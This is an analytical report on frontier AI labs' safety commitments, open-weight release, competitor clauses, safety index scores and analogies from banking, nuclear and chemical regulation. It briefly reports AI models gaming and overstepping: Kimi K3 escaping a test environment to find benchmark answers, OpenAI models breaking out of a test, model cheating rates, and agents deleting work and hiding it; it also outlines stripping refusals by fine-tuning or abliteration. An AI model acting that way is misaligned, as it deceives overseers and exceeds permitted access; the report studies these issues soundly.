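In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, the company's Kimi K3 drew criticism because it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. On 23 October, Moonshot released a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights.

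Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the text its new Kimi model learned from and from the model's practice tasks, but kept general coding. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company aimed not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The comparison scores come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

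| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen 57.2 points from one version to the next. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool than any Moonshot had given away before.

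The order of the scores is more favourable to Moonshot. DeepSeek's model was already available, and an uncut K3.1 Pro would have beaten it on this test. The released version doesn't, so Moonshot kept to its stated aim. An outside ranking by Artificial Analysis also supports this, placing DeepSeek second overall and first among open models for cybersecurity (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). But under such a marginal-risk standard, Moonshot could match a more dangerous DeepSeek model next year and still say it hasn't extended the frontier.

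Moonshot also sacrificed fairly little of commercial value. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so it kept the skill that most customers pay for. China had proposed its export controls on AI hacking tools only the week before. Moonshot must have planned the training much earlier, but it may well have anticipated the rules.

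Moonshot's cut still counts as modest restraint. The company paid to weaken one of its product's capabilities, told the public by how much, and published a number that also showed how dangerous the model remained. None of the other three Chinese companies has publicly made a comparable cut. Z.ai came closest with a staged release of GLM-5.3, which Concordia AI reported in September. Anthropic gave up more when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale, but a lab that sells access can postpone a general release and still earn money from selected customers. A lab that publishes its weights doesn't have that option, because it can't choose who gets them.

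### What is left after a download

A downloaded model comes without the filters and account monitoring that run on a company's own servers. It keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them by training the model a little further on examples of compliance, or by abliteration, a technique that finds and suppresses the internal activity that produces refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easily people can misuse the model.

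The comparison between GLM-5.2 and the American models is slightly unfair to Z.ai, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use in its service, while the American models had their filters switched on. But it is a fair picture of what an attacker can get, because an attacker can run GLM-5.2 the same way.

Removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did, lasts better because a user can't unlock a skill the model never learned and would have to teach it. But hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which is probably why K3.1 Pro could still solve four tasks in five. The method should work better for specialised knowledge that most customers never need, such as how to make a pathogen more contagious.

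Restrictive licences, like the one under which Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, offer little protection because criminals can ignore their terms. The China technology expert Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and runs the server, not on who made the model. She is right about privacy, since an American firm that runs a Chinese model on its own machines sends no data to China. But the same point is alarming for misuse, because the person running the server may be the attacker.

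Nobody can recall published weights, so an open-weight lab has to get more right before release than a closed lab, which can still add protections after a failure, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Moonshot replies that open models help defenders too, especially organisations with old software that nobody else inspects. Whether this benefit outweighs the danger depends on whether defenders fix flaws in their software faster than attackers find them.

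### Nationality, openness or company policy

In the Index, nationality and openness are hard to separate. All three Chinese companies publish weights, and so does Mistral. These four and xAI took the bottom five places. Mistral is the only one that is open but not Chinese, and it scored lowest of all. This suggests that being Chinese isn't what lowers a company's grade, though one company isn't enough to prove it.

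Openness predicts the risk of misuse better than nationality does, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model wherever its developer is based. Neither helps much in predicting which models will misbehave unprompted. In Gray Swan's tests, the open-weight models cheated less often than the worst closed models from Google and xAI. How a company trains its models seems to matter more for this kind of misbehavior. Company policy also explains why Z.ai answered the Index's questions and DeepSeek didn't, and why Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability.

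Openness is a company policy and can change. Alibaba kept its Qwen-3.7 model closed, then returned to open release with the next one. Testing the two models side by side, with Alibaba's own filters running on the closed one, would show how much protection the company gave up by publishing the weights, while holding nationality and management constant.

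## Whether rivalry has pulled safety promises down or up

A lab can change its safety promises as freely as its policy on open release, and several labs have changed theirs with their rivals in mind. Some safety frameworks now contain a competitor clause, which ties a lab's duties to what other labs do. A race to the bottom, in which each lab lowers its safety effort because its rivals do, should show first in these clauses. In Amodei's race to the top, labs would instead copy one another's best practices. Since 2023, the leading labs have weakened their most demanding promise, to stop, while adding many less demanding ones.

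### Anthropic's widening exception

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, shows how the exceptions to that promise grew.

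The 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, in a case where AI would help stop it. The October 2024 exception was much broader and did not require a rival to threaten catastrophe. Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

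On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes Anthropic's existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, while the second now includes security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if rivals fell short. Now it starts from a lower level and will raise it only if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

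### A gap where the pressure is greatest

By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. An appendix to that version sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct determines Anthropic's duties.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
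| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

The first two rows don't cover the case in which a careless competitor is close behind. The race models predict that the temptation to cut corners is strongest in this case, for which Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

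The second row is also hard to satisfy, because a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only about 41% of the time. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Since every row requires clear or strong evidence, the company is free to go ahead when it is in doubt.

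A model also counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help design a new pathogen but met neither condition would not trigger either of the first two commitments.

The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use its rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger others already pose, its board and its independent trust must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish how its protections compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. It has promised to disclose when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the added risk is small.

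### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic, the lab with the best safety record, justifies weakening its own safety promise by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is very close to the critics' systemic claim that the competing labs fail as a group.

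Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its model added. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks, which is the option they prefer. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

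Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, so they saw less to lose than other critics did. But they grant that a promise a company will probably break still has some value, because breaking it is embarrassing. A real pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved them to act. Williams and Freund doubt that reporting that the risk was unacceptable would have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. They also fear that other labs will copy the weaker promise without copying the new reports.

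### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI adopted its clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company weaken its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that Tegmark was among the clause's critics.

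Staying more protective than a careless rival is a weak limit. If Grok 4.5 counted as a High-capability system, OpenAI could let the cost of defeating its safeguards fall from FAR.AI's estimate of more than $14,000 to $100 and still be more protective than xAI, whose safeguards cost $58 to defeat. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent that, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. If its model is more capable than the rival's, weaker safeguards would give attackers better help than they could get elsewhere, so an honest assessment should rule out weakening them greatly.

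OpenAI took more care to keep its thresholds from drifting. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's latest release can't make a dangerous model count as ordinary. But when OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The competitor clause covers Critical systems as well, so a rival's conduct could loosen that requirement too.

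In 2026 OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, although the clause allows it to weaken them. When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI said the model required stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power. That is a heavy burden for a company in a close race, and OpenAI accepted it after its own models had broken out of a test. An embarrassing accident may therefore affect a lab's precautions more than a rival's carelessness does.

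The clause may not last. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework that would make this proposal a rule.

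### Google DeepMind and Meta

In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In the framework's second version, Google DeepMind (2025) described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did the same. Anthropic divided its policy along much the same line a year later. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind has since effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

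At least one revision has strengthened a lab's safety promises. In April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its safety framework, which set a stricter security standard. The same analysis describes this version as an improvement overall, though the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, needed no separate exception because Meta built the comparison with competitors into its thresholds. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, and a model would no longer meet that test once a competitor had released an equally dangerous one. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement in April 2026 and called it significantly more rigorous. The Future of Life Institute's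 reviewers also saw improvements but thought Meta had backslid on pausing.

The dates don't quite support one reviewer's charge that Anthropic "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made their commitments conditional on competitors' behavior before Anthropic dropped its pledge, although Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 came before either change. The labs may have copied loopholes from one another, much as they copied safeguards.

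All four companies have weaker pause pledges than they once did. This is the best evidence for a race to the bottom, since the race models predict that labs will become equally lax about costly precautions such as pausing.

### Promises that spread

Labs have copied less demanding promises much more readily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including the chipmaker NVIDIA, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Williams and Freund say that many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. OpenAI acknowledges in its own framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. It also acknowledges that Meta's framework helped to shape its criteria for which dangers to track, so even a lab with a fairly poor safety record can have an idea worth adopting.

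Rivalry deserves only part of the credit for the labs' safety frameworks. METR first proposed responsible scaling policies, as OpenAI notes in a document on its legal compliance. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments got companies to promise frameworks. Legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching when five labs published fuller versions. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, which are among the companies that most need a framework, still have none.

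Actual safeguards have also spread only partially. If labs reliably copied the best available protection, the Google and xAI models would not have had the weaknesses that FAR.AI found.

A better example is Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models, which began two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. No customer had asked for the search, and its results embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic may have acted partly out of fear that someone else would find the same problem there, but OpenAI's disclosure still improved a competitor's practice.

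The last row of Anthropic's table also commits it to trying to match other labs' safety improvements. If OpenAI's new monitoring is significantly better than its own, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it, even with a 20% penalty in computing power, provided its burden would not be much greater than OpenAI's. Williams and Freund want other companies to adopt the same rule. It has the opposite effect of a clause that lets a lab lower its standards towards those of the worst performer, although Anthropic decides what counts as a significant improvement.

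Customers may push in the same direction. Rinehart (2026) argues that they reward alignment, which makes sense when they are harmed by its absence. A business that gives an agent access to its files will prefer one that doesn't delete a colleague's work and hide the fact. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell heavily to such businesses, also had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. But a customer gains almost nothing when a model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, and may lose something if the filters also block legitimate biology. Customers have even less reason to pay for the security of the model file. The market can therefore make models more reliable in everyday use without doing much to prevent their theft or their use in making weapons.

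### Four editions of the Index

The AI Safety Index gives a rough measure of whether the labs are becoming more alike. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions, with the following overall scores out of 4.3.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
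| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

Between the last two editions, seven of the eight scores fell and only Meta's rose. The mean dropped from 1.56 to 1.39, while the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19. The top three hardly moved, and xAI and DeepSeek accounted for about 70% of all the points lost. This fits neither a race to the bottom, which should pull the leaders down towards the rest, nor a race to the top, which should pull the rest up.

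Some of the decline may come from changes in method. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators to the domain on current harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. It also added a reviewer, Robert Trager of Oxford University and GovAI. If every company had lost one full letter grade in that domain, the mean would have fallen by about 0.17, roughly the actual decline. The new indicators can't plausibly explain the falls at xAI and DeepSeek, because each company would have needed to lose more than three full grades in the domain. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, which gave reviewers less to credit.

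The longer series looks more hopeful. For the six companies in all four editions, the mean score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, before falling to 1.63. The gap between them went from 1.48 to 2.02, down to 1.57 and back to 2.01, so their scores have not steadily converged or diverged. The institute's indicators have changed since 2024, and scores at the low end are erratic. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points and lost 0.55 within a year without ever publishing a safety framework.

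All four labs that weakened their pause pledges scored higher on the Index in July 2026 than in December 2024. They now test more, publish more and have more detailed policies. These changes raise their scores, and a lab can make most of them without delaying a product. Because the overall score averages dozens of indicators, it can rise while the promise that would matter most in an emergency gets weaker.

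### Calls to slow down together

Labs that no longer promise to pause on their own have begun to say they would pause if their rivals did too. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But these statements applied only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The labs did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

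These conditions have the same weakness as the second row of Anthropic's table, because any one company can release all the others from their promises. A lab that waits for everyone also gives up the good it could do alone, which in Gan's scenario was about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

Pressure grew in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the leaders of rival labs agreed. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Later that month, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI asked for common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States in the lead.

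OpenAI became more specific on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes. At each agreed limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before going further. The first check would be of how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit.

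The proposal improves on the earlier calls because it names something to measure and something to prove. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company has not set the first limit or specified what evidence a lab would need to pass. Two labs could therefore sign the proposal today and still disagree about whether either should stop.

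### The antitrust suit

A joint slowdown also carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

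The worry has some basis, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint pause would be such an agreement, whatever its motive. Similar public statements by several executives are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed pact would be. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks that a verifiable pause would need. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

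The legal risk is only a partial excuse. A lab can still pause alone, as OpenAI did for eleven days that same month. Labs can also ask for a law, since companies don't make an agreement with one another by obeying the same law.

### Pressure and pretext

Rivalry can explain why a lab dropped a promise only if keeping it would have set the lab back against its competitors. Keeping the pause pledge clearly would have, and so would securing models against theft by states, which takes years of effort and slows a company's own researchers. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, says that the highest level of such security isn't currently possible, according to Williams and Freund. If he is right, technical limits also contributed, and Anthropic would have had to revise its security promise even without competitors.

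Fixing other omissions would put a company at much less of a disadvantage. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have let a competitor overtake it. Nor would a competitor overtake OpenAI if it stopped letting executives override the Safety Advisory Group, or adopted a formal policy on reporting serious incidents. A company that blames competition for such gaps is making an excuse.

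Anthropic's case is harder to judge because of its timing. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful lab pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Weakening the promise in advance can be sensible, because a company in the middle of a crisis is badly placed to rewrite its rules. But it also means that no particular act by a rival forced the change, and outsiders can't check a prediction as they could an event.

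A lab's lobbying is a better test, because a company that really wants to be careful but is held back by competition should welcome a rule that also binds its competitors. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic did less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning implied it should. Amodei has since outlined a law with mandatory audits, which partly answers the complaint. OpenAI does worse on this test if Bores is right that it worked to weaken or defeat audit requirements in several states while asking for shared standards.

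Governments also cite rivalry as a reason not to pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, according to Axios. Yet the US government can evidently stop a leading American model. In June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

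Bessent's argument also depends on how close Chinese labs are to American ones. In May 2026, CAISI, part of his own government, estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. Anthropic faces the most competitive pressure from OpenAI, and Coxon left Anthropic over what he saw as a race between the two companies. Since both are subject to American law, a binding American rule could relieve much of the pressure on each of them without Beijing's agreement, as long as the American lead lasts.

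## How other industries and AI laws treat firms of uneven quality

A binding American rule would cover careful and careless labs alike, so its drafters would have to decide how much each lab's record should count. Regulators in older industries have faced the same choice. Banking and nuclear power combine industry-wide rules with a judgement of each firm. The chemical industry tried a shared code that members could ignore without penalty, and this approach worked less well.

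### Licensing banks one at a time

A company that wants to open a bank must show that it qualifies, even if existing banks are sound. Regulators check its capital, business plan and owners, and they apply a "fit and proper" test to the people who will run the bank. The European Central Bank, for example, considers a director's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and whether the board as a whole has the skills it needs. After the bank opens, supervisors keep assessing it and can make a weak bank hold more capital than a strong one.

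These tests can miss risks that sound banks create together. Suppose each of five banks has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 10 billion. If all five hold the same assets and fail together, the chance is 1 in 100. An inspector who looked at one bank at a time would find a 1% risk in both cases. Careful banks can also hurt one another in a crisis, when each sells assets to protect itself and the sales push prices down.

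Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have added requirements that don't depend on how well a bank is run. They can make all banks in a country build up extra capital during a credit boom. International standards also add between 1 and 3.5 percentage points to the capital requirements of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. A well-run bank that has to meet these requirements is still fit to hold its licence.

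If all frontier labs shared a flaw in their training method, they would resemble five banks holding the same assets. But bank supervisors can measure capital and loan losses, while AI regulators have no agreed measure of how close a lab is to a catastrophe.

Banking also shows that large firms can misjudge their own risks. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let big investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied self-policing in several industries. Companies such as Bear Stearns then failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

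### Grades behind closed doors

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They acted out of self-interest because they recognized, in the words of INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), that "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility". Rees's history, based on more than a hundred interviews, is titled *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament.

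An INPO team of about 20 people visits each site roughly every two years. When the oil spill commission studied the system around 2010, about a third of a team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks on site and watched how operators handled simulator exercises. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced).

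Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and named no others. About 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and most of the rest had a 3 or 4.

The industry's mutual insurer also used the grades to set premiums, charging better plants less. This rewarded care financially, as defenders of individual judgement want for AI labs. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. But a good grade never exempted a plant from the next inspection or from the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant down.

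INPO got much of its power from the NRC. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO found the owner's response inadequate, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

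In the early 1980s a typical American reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 most had none, and workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. INPO can't be given all the credit, because the NRC and the insurers were also pressing for improvement, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent the corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, discovered in 2002. INPO partly blamed the corrosion on a poor safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial.

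Frontier labs are also few, and a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. But they lack the regulation that limited competition between utilities and an agency able to punish cheats, both of which helped INPO. Utilities did keep sharing safety information after deregulation made some of them competitors, but a utility selling electricity could describe a fault in its pumps without giving away its next product. INPO also pays its inspectors industry salaries. Doing the same for AI evaluators would address Karpf's worry that poorly paid evaluators will want jobs at the labs, but not his worry about who provides the money.

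The commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil and saw a warning in the industry's existing body, the American Petroleum Institute. The institute wrote safety standards and also lobbied for oil companies, and an industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". INPO, by contrast, does not lobby to promote nuclear power.

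The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Differences between the waters may explain part of the gap. The commission thought the gap depended on safety cultures and regulatory systems. If so, a company's safety record partly reflects how it is regulated, as well as how the company itself behaves.

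### A code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices required of all members. The code specified procedures but let companies set their own targets for cutting pollution and grade their own progress. When researchers first tested the results, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

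King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members, using official emissions reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirtier than its peers. They averaged the results for each firm and looked at how quickly firms improved.

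Firms that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Neither of King and Lenox's tests found that membership made firms improve faster. In the simpler test, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but this second test was weak because it relied only on the few firms that joined or left.

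The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the code would have seemed successful to anyone who looked only at members. AI labs have no comparable control group, so the rise in their average AI Safety Index score since 2024 can't show that their voluntary frameworks made them safer.

Later research was more mixed. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. With a different statistical method, the estimate was 0.66. One possible reason membership reduced accidents but not pollution is that accidents damage the company's own plant and injure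 its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary code for AI labs, like customer pressure, should do more to make agents reliable than to stop people from using AI to make weapons.

A code can also protect an industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accident did less harm to the others after the industry set up Responsible Care. King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen, because it makes good and bad firms look alike to outsiders. They suggest that effective self-regulation may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders. Responsible Care moved in that direction in 2005, when it began requiring every member to undergo an independent audit, the subject of *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

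### California and New York select by size

American AI laws also define a class of firms, but by size rather than conduct. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It adds duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a state department must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

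Every developer in the class must publish a report on each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must disclose the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played.

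SB 53 does not treat labs with better records more leniently. In one respect a careful lab is worse off, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A promise to stop before a dangerous threshold is much easier to enforce than a promise only to consider stopping. The law makes promises more credible, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to weaken them. A minimum standard for what frameworks must contain would remove much of that incentive.

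New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it covers much the same firms as California's law and requires similar frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also creates an AI office within the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers, but the office won't license labs the way the department licenses banks.

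### Who signed the European code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, whatever the developer's revenue or record. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

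The Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 divided the frontier labs as follows.

| Signature | Labs |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Safety and Security only | xAI |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai |

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 because it thought the code restricted innovation (Kroet, 2025). It still has to obey the AI Act, and it has since signed a separate European Commission code on labelling AI-generated content. xAI must show by other means that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright.

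Signatures are a poor guide to the labs' records. Mistral signed everything and came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. This shouldn't be surprising, since Responsible Care attracted some of the dirtier chemical firms. But the European code, unlike Responsible Care, is backed by law.

Signing the EU code of practice does bring lighter treatment. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed*, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A lab gets these advantages for agreeing to a method of compliance, before anyone knows how well it will comply. The code comes closer to rewarding results when it lets a developer skip an outside evaluation for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full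 process. Because this exemption depends on the model, a lab with a poor record could also qualify.

### Stopping a single release

The US government went further than any of these laws on 12 June 2026, when it restricted two particular models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that an export control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, but it kept selling its other models.

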